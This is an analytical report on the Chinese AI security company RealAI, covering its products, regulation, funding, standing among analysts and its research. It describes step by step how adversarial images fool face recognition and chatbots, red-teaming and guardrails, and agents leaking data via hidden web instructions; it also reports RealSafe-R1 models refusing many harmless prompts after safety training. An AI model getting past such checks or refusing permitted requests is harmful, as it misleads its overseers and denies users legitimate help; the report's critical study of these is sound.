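# RealAI's place in Chinese AI safety, and how it compares with Western AI safety organisations

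## What RealAI is, what it sells and which rules its customers face

RealAI (瑞莱智慧, Ruilai Zhihui) is a Beijing company that sells protection for AI systems. Its software tests AI models for weaknesses, filters their inputs and outputs, and detects AI-generated fake images and video. The company started in July 2018 with backing from Tsinghua University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the profile that RealAI (2025) attached to a recruitment notice.

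Tian Tian is RealAI's chief executive and Xiao Zihao is a co-founder. The company grew out of an institute whose president in 2021 was Zhang Bo, a Tsinghua professor. That year, *RealAI says next-gen AI needed for China tech edge* (Cheng, 2021), in China Daily, quoted Tian and Zhang, who said that current AI breaks down when data or knowledge runs short. RealAI's slogan of "third-generation AI" comes from the same line of thought: the first generation used hand-written knowledge, the second learns from data, and the third should be more reliable because it combines the two. Another Tsinghua professor, Zhu Jun, holds a chair in computer science. *Jun Zhu* (GESDA, 2025), a short profile from a Geneva science foundation, lists adversarial robustness among his interests. This is the study of how models behave when their input is deliberately manipulated. RealAI works on the same subject, which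 was its original business. Neither article gives either professor a post at the company.

English accounts sometimes misname RealAI's parent. Notrice (2024) calls it the Institute for AI Industry Research, a different Tsinghua body, in *AI Technology Provider RealAI Completes New Round of Strategic Financing*, but prints the correct Chinese name next to it.

### One word for safety and security

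RealAI's field is called 人工智能安全 in Chinese, or AI *anquan*. *Anquan* is the everyday word for being out of danger, and it covers both safety (the system does no harm) and security (nobody can attack the system). Food safety, cybersecurity and national security all use the same two characters in Chinese, and translators choose the English word from context.

"Safety" and "security" are both correct translations in RealAI's case, and the choice between them is close to arbitrary. When the company launched a product in June 2024, TMTPost's *China's RealAI Launches World's First Real-Time AI Content Detection Tool* called RealAI an "AI safety company", while Sixth Tone's *China Has a Problem With AI Fraud* described a startup specialising in "AI security technology". Tian himself discusses the full range of risks. At the launch of what was essentially an anti-fraud tool, he told TMTPost that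 superintelligence would need a comprehensive safety system, and that there might be no second chance to build one.

Official usage is just as broad. In *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk for the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI, Ng described Communist Party study materials that group AI with cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters. So a Chinese source can truthfully call RealAI a leading AI anquan company based on its firewalls. The label alone doesn't show whether the company works on problems such as loss of human control over advanced AI.

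### How an adversarial example gets past a face check

RealAI's early customers, by its own account to Sixth Tone, included major Chinese banks, mobile networks and technology firms that wanted to protect their platforms and face-recognition systems. Its product RealSafe, which Cheng compares to antivirus software and a firewall for AI models, tests algorithms by attacking them and also looks for backdoors, meaning hidden triggers that someone planted during training. (A second early product, RealSecure, converted ordinary machine-learning programs into versions that several parties could run together without exposing their data.)

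The attack that made this a business works roughly like this:

1. A face-recognition network turns a photo into a list of a few hundred numbers. Two photos of the same person give similar lists. The bank stores one list when the customer enrols.
2. At login the network computes a new list from the camera image. If it is similar enough to the stored one, the system accepts the face.
3. The attacker starts from a photo of his own face and calculates, for every pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would bring his list closer to the victim's. Calculus gives the answer for all the pixels at once, using the same procedure that engineers use to train the network.
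4. He shifts each pixel a tiny step in the helpful direction, recalculates and repeats, with a cap on the total change so that a person looking at the photo notices nothing.

If *f* is the network, *x* the attacker's photo and *t* the victim's, the attacker looks for a disturbance δ that makes *f*(*x* + δ) as similar as possible to *f*(*t*) without changing any pixel by more than a small amount ε. Each change has a trivial effect alone, but a photo has tens of thousands of pixels, and all the changes increase the similarity.

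The attacker doesn't always need access to the bank's own neural network, because a pattern computed on a similar one often works on the target too. He can't edit pixels in front of a real camera, so he optimises the pattern for many angles and lighting conditions and prints it on a sticker or a pair of glasses. Unlike a deepfake, the result need not look like the victim to a human. Defenders can add such examples to the training data, which usually makes the network somewhat less accurate on ordinary photos, or they can run a separate check for suspicious input.

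### Deepfake detection and RealBelieve

A deepfake detector is usually a classifier. Engineers collect genuine and fake images, label each one, and train a network to give high scores to the fakes and low scores to the rest. Then they choose a threshold above which the software raises an alarm. The network mostly learns to detect traces left by particular generators, such as a seam where a swapped face meets the neck, odd regularities in fine texture, or flicker between frames.

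Detectors are therefore weakest against new generators. These leave different traces, or fewer of them, and a detector may score their output as genuine because nothing in its training set looked like it. Video compression makes detection harder still by removing fine detail. Mixed content is a separate problem. If a fraudster takes a real recording and changes only the mouth, nearly all of each frame is still genuine. If a person drafts a text and a model polishes it, even the correct label is unclear.

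RealBelieve, the company's product from June 2024, works like an antivirus program. It scans text, images and video while the user browses a page or sits in a Zoom call, and displays a pop-up warning when it detects AI-generated material. TMTPost reports that it also scans audio and lets users upload files. Xiao Zihao told Sixth Tone that the launch of OpenAI's video generator Sora in February 2024 prompted the move into consumer products, and that development took three months, most of which went into shrinking the company's existing detectors to run on an ordinary computer.

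The company's headline claim was that RealBelieve can flag content that is "over 90% AI-generated" within milliseconds. The percentage describes how much of the content is AI-generated, not the tool's accuracy. The claim gives neither the share of fakes the tool misses nor how often it flags genuine calls. False alarms matter a great deal for a tool that runs all day. Suppose one video call in a thousand is fake, and a detector catches 95% of fakes but wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls. Over 100,000 calls, it raises 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones. The claim also covers the easier cases, since Xiao Zihao named the blending of human and AI material as the company's biggest challenge.

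Sixth Tone got an outside opinion from Xiao Yanghua, a computer scientist at Fudan University in Shanghai. He called real-time detection a step forward because older tools could take up to a minute. But he said detection can only contain fraud for a while, and that lasting solutions need regulators.

RealAI put Chinese losses from AI fraud at 16.7 million yuan in 2023 and 185.7 million in the first part of 2024, an elevenfold increase. Most of that increase may come from a single case. TMTPost reports that a deepfake video conference fraud in Hong Kong in February 2024 cost one company HK$200 million, or about 185 million yuan at the exchange rate of the time.

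RealAI launched RealBelieve, a consumer product, as a beta and gave no date for general release. There is no public evidence that a full release followed. The company's 2025 profile mentions only a detection platform, in a passage about government, finance, education and security clients, so its move into consumer products may have been brief.

### Red-teaming and guardrails for large models

By April 2024 RealAI had two business lines, which Notrice translates as the "Large Model Security Base" and the "AI-generated Content Detection Base". The first is for organisations that want to use a large model but worry about what it will do. In *这个团队给AI大模型装“护栏”* (2026), a brief item in Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报), Tian described its two parts as a red-team model that attacks mainstream large models to find their faults, and guardrails that keep a deployed model's output controllable and within the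 rules.

In the usual design, a red-team model writes prompts meant to draw out forbidden answers and sends them to the target. A second model or a person scores the replies, and the red-team model then writes variations on the prompts that worked. The customer gets a list of the weaknesses found. Customers who can't or don't want to retrain their model can add a guardrail. One filter checks the user's request before it reaches the model, another checks the answer before it reaches the user, and either can block or replace the text. Strict filters also block harmless requests, so every customer has to decide how much over-refusal to accept. The alternative is to retrain the model, as RealAI has done with its own RealSafe-R1. The newspaper printed no figures on how well the attacks or the guardrails work.

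RealAI's customer count is uncertain. In April 2024 Notrice reported more than 300 "leading enterprises", including several ministries and banks. Two months later Tian told TMTPost that the company had served over 100 clients in government, finance and other sectors. The 2025 profile gives "several hundred". One number may cover everyone who ever bought anything and another only larger contracts. All three figures come from the company, and none comes with a list of names. A few hundred institutional customers is plausible for a firm of this kind, but unconfirmed.

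### The rules that create demand

Some of the demand comes from regulation. The Cyberspace Administration of China (国家网信办, or CAC), the national internet regulator, has added AI rules in stages since 2022. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview from the law firm Han Kun, starts with the rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022. Under these rules, a recommendation service must file its algorithm with the CAC and undergo a security assessment if it has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", which roughly means that it could sway or organise the public. Rules on deepfakes and other "deep synthesis" followed in January 2023.

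The most important rules for large models are the Interim Measures for generative AI (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 国家网信办) and six other authorities issued them on 10 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. Article 2 applies them to services that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies and institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

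*广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local firms from Guangzhou's industry bureau (广州市工业和信息化局), explains the procedure. A provider whose service could influence public opinion carries out a security assessment and files through the CAC's provincial office, which forwards the application to the national office. An app that only calls another provider's filed model through an interface goes through a simpler registration.

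Companies look to a February 2024 document from the standards committee TC260 for what the assessment should contain. It covers the training data, the model and the provider's protective measures. Jia (贾), a scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, stresses in the policy paper *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平* that the document is not binding and that its effect depends on how regulators, developers and outside assessors use it. Ng's impression was that self-assessments largely follow it anyway. Under the document, providers should also watch for deception, self-replication and help with weapons, but in 2024 Ng found no concrete tests for these. A vendor of testing tools therefore had more to sell in tests for forbidden content than in tests for frontier AI risk.

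Providers had filed 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). By 31 October 2026 the total had reached 1,245, with another 955 apps and functions on the lighter register, according to 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Apps already online must display the name and filing number of the model they use.

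Labelling is the other source of demand. 国家网信办's *关于印发《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》的通知* (2025), which the CAC and three other authorities issued on 7 March 2025, requires service providers to label synthetic content from 1 September 2025. Visible labels, which are meant for people to notice, can be a notice in or beside a text, a spoken or rhythmic cue in audio, or a mark on an image or a video's opening frame. Hidden labels sit in the file's metadata and must include the fact that the content is synthetic, the provider's name or code, and a content number, according to 央视网's *人工智能生成合成内容标识、传播、审核等如何发展*, a state broadcaster's summary. A mandatory technical standard with the same start date, 国家标准化管理委员会's *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025), specifies the formats. Its title classes labelling as "cybersecurity technology", another example of how broadly the term anquan is used.

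Online platforms also have a duty to check uploads for labels. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), an entry in an English-language database of AI laws, includes preserving the labels among the requirements. A detector is useful because a fraudster who runs a generator on his own computer doesn't label the output as an honest provider would, and the ban on removing labels is unlikely to deter him.

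Nearly all these duties apply to services, and the generative AI duties don't apply to a model that nobody offers to the public. However, Han Kun (2023) points out that a company supplying a model through a programming interface counts as a service provider, and that firms supplying deepfake technology to others must also file. The exemption still matters for RealAI, because its best-documented markets are government and finance. The Interim Measures don't cover an assistant that a bank provides only to its staff, but they may well cover a bank's public chatbot. Filing rules can explain why app developers buy tests and filters, but fear of an embarrassing or costly failure is probably a better explanation for why a ministry would.

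### The 2026 funding rounds

In July 2026 RealAI announced two funding rounds, B1 and B2, worth a combined "several hundred million yuan". *AI安全技术公司瑞莱智慧完成数亿元B轮融资* (可, 2026), a news item in National Business Daily, lists the investors as a digital trade fund of the state-owned China Merchants Group, a Tsinghua alumni seed fund, Xinglian Capital (星连资本), Fudi Venture Capital (福迪创投), and Zhuoyuan Asia and Zhuoyuan Capital (卓源). Beijing's AI industry investment fund had invested in an earlier round in April 2024. The coverage gives neither an exact sum nor a valuation. *瑞莱智慧完成数亿元B轮融资* (投中网, 2026), from the investment site ChinaVenture, matches the newspaper item almost word for word, so both probably reprint the company's announcement.

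The stated purpose is to develop and sell "safe and trustworthy large-model systems" so that large models can enter critical business operations at scale. This is more ambitious than adding guardrails to systems that others have built. A vendor of whole systems supplies the model, the application and the protection in one contract, which is worth more and is harder for the customer to replace. Only DoNews' *瑞莱智慧完成数亿元B1/B2轮融资* names finance and government as the targets, and the site marks that text as machine-generated. It would be weak evidence by itself, but it fits the sectors that RealAI already claims.

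The money seems to be speeding up a change that had already begun. According to Notrice, a RealAI large model for policy work was in use in Beijing by April 2024. The 2025 profile gives the company two focuses, AI anquan and large-model applications for particular sectors. The vacancies listed below it include engineers for an in-house large-model platform and a scientist willing to be stationed in Guangxi, in the far south, which are roles typical of a firm that installs systems for clients. This change makes RealAI less suitable as an independent tester, because a company that sells complete systems has a stake in how they score. In August 2026 Tian still described RealAI to 北京青年报 as an AI anquan company, and the new field he mentioned was embodied intelligence, meaning robots.

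## How analysts and institutional records place RealAI within China

Concordia AI, the social enterprise for which Ng gave the talk on Chinese policy, publishes regular English-language surveys of Chinese AI safety. In the 107-slide Spring 2024 edition, *The State of AI Safety in China*, Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024) mention RealAI once. In a sentence about robustness, they credit "RealAI researchers" and Zhu Jun's Statistical AI and Learning Group (TSAIL) at Tsinghua with a joint study of how Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V respond to manipulated images.

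One sentence is very little for a company with RealAI's reputation, but much of the explanation lies in how Concordia counts.

### What Concordia's surveys measure

Zhou and colleagues collected papers and preprints on frontier models from April 2023 to May 2024 to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. They counted large models and some models for scientific research as frontier models. They found nearly 15 papers a month in the last six months and 6 a month in the seven before, or roughly 130 in total. They then took the last two or three authors listed on each paper, since these people had probably guided the work. A lab counted as a "key research group" if one of its researchers was among these last-listed authors on at least three papers.

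Eleven groups qualified, compared with 13 under a looser rule in the October 2023 edition. Five of those 13 had published too little since then, two Tsinghua groups under the same professor became one entry, and four new groups were added.

Zhou and colleagues count only papers on frontier models, which excludes most of RealAI's original field, such as research on fooling a bank's face-recognition network. They acknowledge that they leave out many safety-relevant papers on smaller models. Their scheme includes deepfake detection, but their example is a study that used large language models as detectors. Research on ordinary classifiers of the kind RealAI sells would not count.

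The rule about senior authors also works against RealAI. In computer science the last name on a paper is usually the professor's, so a joint paper with Tsinghua counts towards the professor's lab even if RealAI's engineers did much of the work. A company can still qualify, as ByteDance's Responsible AI team did, but it needs its own senior researchers as last authors.

TSAIL itself is probably not on the list. The text of the slides names ten of the eleven groups, and TSAIL is not among them, although the slides describe a second TSAIL paper, on jailbreaking multi-agent AI systems. The eleventh group may well be Tianjin University's language-processing lab, which also has two papers in the slides and, unlike TSAIL, appears in their list of acronyms.

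RealAI's absence from the industry chapter is harder to explain by the report's method. The chapter covers private firms, including Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Ant Group, and even includes Ant's unverifiable claim that nearly 20% of its large-model technical staff work on ethics. But it is mostly about how developers handle their own models, so a vendor that sells protection to developers doesn't fit well there. Concordia also discloses that it has taken consulting fees from unnamed companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and says none of this work was related to the report.

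RealAI's speciality was an established part of state-funded AI research in China before alignment was, and it looks marginal mainly in a survey that starts from frontier AI risk. Zhou and colleagues describe a 20 million yuan call from the National Natural Science Foundation of China in which one of 11 research directions covers data poisoning, backdoors, adversarial examples and tests of fairness and reliability. The foundation had issued similar calls in 2022 and 2023. Its first call for projects on value alignment, worth 3 million yuan, came in 2024.

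Concordia later gave vendors their own section, "Safety as a Service", at the end of its 2025 report. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* recommends that section as the best overview of the vendor market.

The next edition came out on 14 July 2026 with an interactive website for exploring Concordia's database of papers and research groups. It identified 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Output had grown from around 36 papers in June 2025 to 57 in April 2026, and Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed institute, had co-authored about a tenth of the papers. At most eight of the key groups, then, are state labs or companies. RealAI could be one of them, but if Concordia has kept its rule about senior authors, the company's joint papers are still credited mainly to Tsinghua.

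RealAI also doesn't appear in the headlines of Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, between May and October 2026, although DeepSeek, ByteDance and the Kimi and GLM models do. This is weak evidence, because developers of famous models are more likely to make headlines.

### Why lists of safety institutions leave vendors out

Western writers on Chinese AI safety have often asked which body is China's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes, a role no private company could fill. Britain and the United States launched the first two such institutes at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, as DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* recounts. A Chinese delegation attended, but China had no institute of its own.

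In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, looked for Chinese bodies that did similar work. It shortlisted the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), Shanghai AI Lab, the standards committee TC260, a Tsinghua policy institute and the Beijing Academy of AI. It did not shortlist RealAI or any other company.

RealAI lacks the public role of the organisations included in IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*. CAICT, for example, is a think tank under the industry ministry, and IAPS thinks it probably has a great deal of influence over companies because it leads the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an association that four central government departments oversee. The subject of RealAI's work wasn't an obstacle to inclusion. The paper's reasons for including Shanghai AI Lab include its evaluation platform OpenCompass,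 which offers a benchmark for robustness to adversarial attacks.

CAICT also runs AI safety tests. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's translation newsletter ChinAI, covers an announcement inviting Chinese companies to register for the year's first batch. CAICT decides what the tests contain, and a firm like RealAI can help clients prepare for them.

China finally presented a counterpart in February 2025, when leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at the French AI summit. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which puts development before safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) places the launch in a period when China was promoting AI as an engine of growth and had also begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks from frontier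 AI. Carnegie examines how China organises and represents itself on frontier risk. RealAI, as a supplier of guardrails to banks, has little bearing on that subject, although a company could conceivably join such a network.

### RealAI among its competitors

ChinaTalk's article is more useful for judging RealAI because it covers the market for safety services. Small vendors on the shopping site Taobao are at the bottom of this market, writing the documents for regulatory filings. The article's author posed as a student startup and got quotes of 15,000 to 80,000 yuan. One quote included a full refund if the regulator rejected the application.

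ChinaTalk puts RealAI in a more formal tier. The company helps clients with filings on request, and it markets monitoring after launch alongside its tests and filters. ChinaTalk describes firms of this kind as more "safety-pilled" than the compliance shops, and says RealAI often publishes high-quality papers. It also credits these firms with work on interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and loss-of-control scenarios, but names no customer that has bought either. The firms wouldn't tell ChinaTalk's author how many customers they had, although RealAI had shared such numbers more freely in 2024.

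Baidu, ByteDance and NetEase sell services similar to RealAI's, often as extensions of older cybersecurity products. SenseTime, a large AI company, has signed a cooperation agreement with RealAI, but ChinaTalk doesn't describe the terms. Testing models for dangerous capabilities before release is the commercial work closest to frontier AI safety, and Zhipu, one of China's leading model developers, has said publicly that it uses NetEase for this.

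The size of the market is unclear. BotSmart, another vendor, puts it at 89 billion yuan in 2024 and 242 billion by 2028. It gives the annual growth rate as 22.3%, but its own figures imply about 28%. ChinaTalk doubts the forecast for other reasons. It says startups can build on open models that have already passed review, which leaves less work for vendors, and that regulators' focus on political and social content gives customers little reason to pay for deeper testing.

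AI agents could change this. An agent that makes payments or operates other software is hard to control with lists of banned words. ChinaTalk guesses that regulators will hold companies liable for what their agents do and leave them to solve the technical problem. Those companies would then want testers who are skilled at attacking systems, as RealAI claims to be.

According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, China's national cybersecurity emergency team warned users of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, in March 2026 that instructions hidden in web pages could make it leak data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published its own guidance, titled "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". Hidden instructions are closely related to adversarial examples, so RealAI could work on them without moving far from its original field. Its larger competitors can also work on them.

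### Standards and voluntary commitments

RealAI has had some part in writing a Chinese safety standard for generative AI, which CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, has translated. The company's full name, Beijing RealAI Intelligent Technology, appears in what is evidently the standard's long list of drafters, along with Tsinghua University, China Mobile, the phone maker Oppo, NetEase and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

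A vendor in a drafting group learns early what its customers will have to prove, and it can argue over the wording. But with so many participants, the list of drafters doesn't show that RealAI shaped any particular requirement. Chinese standards usually list drafters roughly in order of contribution, and RealAI comes after at least ten others.

Ant Group had much more influence over another standard. In April 2024 the World Digital Technology Academy, an international body, released a standard for testing the security of large language models, with a focus on defence against adversarial attacks. The standard's lead authors all came from Ant. Zhou and colleagues also name Baidu, iFLYTEK and Tencent among the Chinese companies that wrote or reviewed this standard or a companion one on generative AI applications. They don't name RealAI, although it built its business on the subject of adversarial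 attacks.

Voluntary commitments are less informative. In December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance released safety commitments by 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, they closely follow the promises developers from several countries made at the Seoul summit that year. In July 2025 companies repeated the commitments under CnAISDA's name, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek was not among them. It is unconfirmed whether RealAI signed either version, or the commitments on AI agents that 13 companies made in February 2026.

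Even a confirmed signature would prove little. *Nathan Goes to China*, an August 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, notes that the Chinese companies that signed up in Seoul never published the risk frameworks they had promised. The host's best guess is that Chinese companies and officials regard standard-setting as the government's job, so a company that published its own framework would be overstepping. If he is right, RealAI's place in a drafting group is a better sign of influence than signing a pledge would be.

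### The company and the university

Tsinghua is important in Chinese AI safety. When Concordia's first report came out in 2023, Ding told Sixth Tone that the field's momentum came partly from labs and researchers, especially at Peking and Tsinghua universities. In July 2026 Tsinghua's College of AI opened an AI safety hub, which the host of The Cognitive Revolution flew to Beijing to see.

But little of this prominence belongs to RealAI. Zhou and colleagues name ten key groups, two of them at Tsinghua, but neither is Zhu Jun's. The Tsinghua figures with the highest profile on extreme risks in 2024 also came from other parts of the university. Zhang Ya-Qin, a dean and former president of Baidu, helped convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists agreed on "red lines" such as autonomous replication and help with weapons. Xue Lan, who heads a Tsinghua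 institute for AI governance, was a key signatory. So were Zhipu's chief executive and, in a personal capacity, ByteDance's head of research, so people from companies could take part. Zhou and colleagues list neither Tian Tian nor Zhu Jun as a key signatory.

RealAI is important partly because a company that earns its income from customers is one of the few ways to do safety research full-time in China outside a university or a state lab. Nick Corvino, in an October 2026 essay that EconoTimes summarises, argues that independent safety researchers there have "basically no money", because philanthropy is limited and the rules for non-profits favour established institutions. RealAI's customers decide what work gets done, though, and so far they have mostly needed to satisfy a regulator or prevent fraud.

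The records suggest that RealAI's influence is modest. It is an established supplier with a seat in at least one national drafting group, and it obtained both that seat and the SenseTime agreement in its own name. The records show no sign that it sets the agenda for regulators or for research on frontier AI risk. Its scientific reputation is hard to separate from Tsinghua's, because the one study that earned it a mention in Concordia's 2024 report was joint work with Zhu Jun's lab there.

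## What RealAI's published research on large models found

*How Robust is Google’s Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which Concordia's 2024 report credits to RealAI and Tsinghua, applied the company's old speciality to chatbots. Google had recently enabled Bard, its chatbot at the time, to accept pictures. The study tested whether the kind of attack that gets past a face check would also make Bard misdescribe a picture.

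### Altered images and the chatbots of 2023

The team slightly altered 100 photographs, changing no colour value by more than 16 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. They couldn't see inside Bard, so they computed the changes on open models and relied on the same changes working on Bard. They then asked Bard to describe each picture. An attack counted as successful only if Bard got the main object wrong. Miscounted objects, wrong colours and invented details didn't count.

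Bard failed on 22 of the 100 altered pictures and once mistook a panda's face for a woman's. The same pictures fooled Microsoft's Bing Chat 26 times, OpenAI's GPT-4V 45 times and Baidu's ERNIE Bot 86 times. With the original photographs, no model made more than four such errors. The small gap between Bard and Bing means little with 100 pictures, but ERNIE Bot clearly did worst. Refusals also affect the ranking, because Bing rejected another 30 of the altered pictures after detecting the noise in them, while GPT-4V rejected none and gave vague descriptions.

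The older work on attacks carried over to large models, at least to the part that handles images. A chatbot that accepts images first converts a picture into a list of numbers, and a language model then writes its answer from that list. Attacks that disturbed the numbers worked on Bard 22% of the time, while attacks that steered the whole system towards a chosen wrong sentence worked only 10% of the time. Dong and colleagues suggest this is because the image-reading parts of different systems are much more alike than their language models.

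The older defences transferred less well to large models. The standard one, adding altered images to the training data, reduces accuracy, can make training take about ten times as long, and may not protect against other kinds of disturbance. The team therefore preferred to clean up images before they reach the model, which works without retraining. This is close to the guardrails that RealAI sells, but the study also showed that such add-ons can fail. Bard already had a filter for violent and pornographic pictures, and 36% of the altered ones got through. A second filter, for faces, did better in three of the four tests, missing between 4% and 8%, but it missed 38% in the test that combined low-resolution photographs with the stronger disturbance.

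The South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists’ attack on ChatGPT shows how criminals can use weak spots* reported only the 38% figure and gave the number of test pictures as 200, when it was 100. The article linked the study to the Bletchley Park summit, which brought a modest experiment a lot of attention. Dong and colleagues had published it at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, where the bar is usually lower for workshops than for the main programme. Researchers still cite the work. For example, *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) uses the 22% figure as evidence that closed commercial models are vulnerable too. But all four products have since changed greatly or disappeared, so the rates no longer apply.

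### Making a model reason before it refuses

By 2025 several of the same researchers had moved on to studying jailbreaks written in ordinary text. Standard safety training teaches a model to open its reply to a harmful request with a refusal. If a jailbreak gets the model through those first few words without refusing, the model often goes on to give the harmful answer.

OpenAI had proposed a remedy for this in December 2024. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer:

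1. OpenAI first trains a model to be helpful, with no safety data at all.
2. It shows the model a request together with the relevant part of its written safety policy, and collects reasoning that refers to the policy.
3. It deletes the policy text from these examples and fine-tunes the model on the rest, so that the model learns both the content of the policy and how to apply it.
4. Finally it uses reinforcement learning, in which a second model that can read the policies scores the answers.

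OpenAI reported that its o1 model resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and other leading models while refusing fewer harmless requests.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR*, wanted the same benefit for ordinary models that don't already reason at length. They fine-tuned a model on examples that GPT-4o had rewritten into separate reasoning steps. The model then generated several continuations of each step, rated its own final answers, and learned to prefer the steps that led to better ones. For the ratings the team needed a formula that puts safety first without rewarding useless answers. If *H* is helpfulness and *S* is safety, both between −1 and 1, the reward is

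*R* = *S* · *H* + 2*S* = *S*(*H* + 2).

Since *H* + 2 is always positive, a safe answer always scores higher than an unsafe one. Helpfulness raises the score of a safe answer and lowers the score of an unsafe one. A safe and fully helpful answer gets 3, and a safe but unhelpful refusal gets 1. Vague unsafe advice gets −1, and detailed instructions for something dangerous get −3.

After three rounds of this, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B (a model with 8 billion parameters) improved from 0.41 to 0.88 on jailbreak tests where 1 is perfect. It also became better at following everyday instructions. When it searched through several candidate answers before replying, its jailbreak score rose to 0.94, level with Anthropic's Claude 3.5. That comparison covers only two jailbreak methods, and STAIR's training data included jailbreak prompts, so it doesn't show that the two models are equally safe in general.

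The team also reproduced OpenAI's deliberative alignment on two open reasoning models and got weaker results than with STAIR. But they left out the reinforcement learning, which is half of the method, and they say this may explain the weaker results.

### How RealAI made RealSafe-R1

DeepSeek's open reasoning model R1 became very popular in early 2025, and researchers soon reported that it often complied with harmful requests. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *RealSafe-R1* that in these cases R1 frequently mentioned the risk in its reasoning and then answered anyway. When asked how to hide a large event from the police, for example, it raised the ethical problem in its reasoning and then recommended encrypted messaging. The team concluded that R1 could already recognise many dangers and mainly lacked a clear rule for how to respond to them.

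The team first tried to supply that rule as OpenAI had, with written policies for different categories of harm. But R1 sometimes reasoned at length about which category a request belonged to, settled on a more permissive one and complied. So the team dropped the policies and used only requests that a model should plainly refuse. They instructed R1, in a single paragraph, to look for legal and ethical risks while thinking, refuse clearly if they were very apparent, and otherwise do as the user asked.

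The team gave R1 this instruction and harmful requests from two public collections, then kept only the responses that explicitly refused. This left 15,000 examples, 10,000 with direct requests and 5,000 with jailbreaks. They then fine-tuned five smaller models on one pass through these examples, without reinforcement learning. These models were "distilled" versions of R1 with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's output. They did not fine-tune the full R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

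Because R1 generated the examples, they resemble the text the distilled models already produce. Older safety data consists mostly of short answers, and training a reasoning model on those tends to damage its reasoning.

Safety improved greatly on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 malicious prompts with replies scored from 0 (no help) to 1 (full compliance). The 32B model's score fell from 0.25 to 0.00 on unaltered prompts, from 0.73 to 0.27 under PAIR, in which another model keeps rewording the request, and from 0.61 to 0.10 under PAP, which wraps the request in a persuasive pretext. The improvement was smaller on harmful requests that real people had sent to ChatGPT. The original 32B model complied fully with 49.8% of these, and RealSafe-R1 with 31.8%.

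### "A slight increase" in refusals

XSTest measures over-refusal with 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, plus 200 harmful ones for comparison. *STAIR* reported results only for the harmful prompts. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues reported results for both sets and described the effect on the harmless prompts as "a slight increase in refusals".

The original 32B model refused 12 of the 250 harmless prompts outright. The 32B version of RealSafe-R1 refused 47, including a question about how best to execute a risky plan. For the 7B model, the number rose from 21 to 222.

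| Model size | Harmless prompts refused, before → after | Harmful prompts refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 18.0% → 72.0% | 35.5% → 85.5% |
| 7B | 8.4% → 88.8% | 35.5% → 98.0% |
| 8B | 6.8% → 35.6% | 24.5% → 87.0% |
| 14B | 4.8% → 23.6% | 24.5% → 87.0% |
| 32B | 4.8% → 18.8% | 26.5% → 81.0% |

"Slight" is wrong for every model in the table, and the problem is more serious for the two smallest. A safe model should refuse harmful prompts much more often than harmless ones, but training narrowed the gap between the 7B model's two refusal rates from 27 percentage points to 9. The model became worse at telling the two apart and refused nearly everything that sounded dangerous. The 32B model did learn the distinction, and its gap grew from 22 points to 62. XSTest consists of deliberately misleading cases, so all these models would refuse far fewer ordinary requests. But a hospital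 or a police force would run into the problem all the time, because its normal questions mention poisons and weapons.

The title's claim of safety "without compromising reasoning capability" holds up better. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the 32B model's score fell from 73.57% to 70.12%, or about one problem in thirty. The 14B model improved by more than that, so chance may explain both changes. All five models lost between 0.6 and 3.6 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The 32B model's average over five general tests rose slightly, but only because of TruthfulQA, which measures whether answers are true. Without it, the average falls by about one point. These losses are small, but they make the title's claim slightly overstated. Strong reasoning also doesn't help users when the model refuses their harmless questions.

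The paper claims that RealSafe-R1 achieves a "more balanced trade-off" than SafeChain, an earlier attempt to make R1 safer, but neither model is balanced. At 8B, SafeChain refused only one of the 250 harmless prompts, but it scored 0.68 under PAIR, hardly better than the original model's 0.71. RealSafe-R1 was much better protected, with a score of 0.25, but it refused 89 of the harmless prompts.

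The team attributes the over-refusal to the lack of harmless requests in the training data. The instruction told R1 to help when there was no clear risk, but every request was harmful and the team deleted every answer that wasn't a refusal, so the models were never trained on an example of helping.

### What later studies made of it

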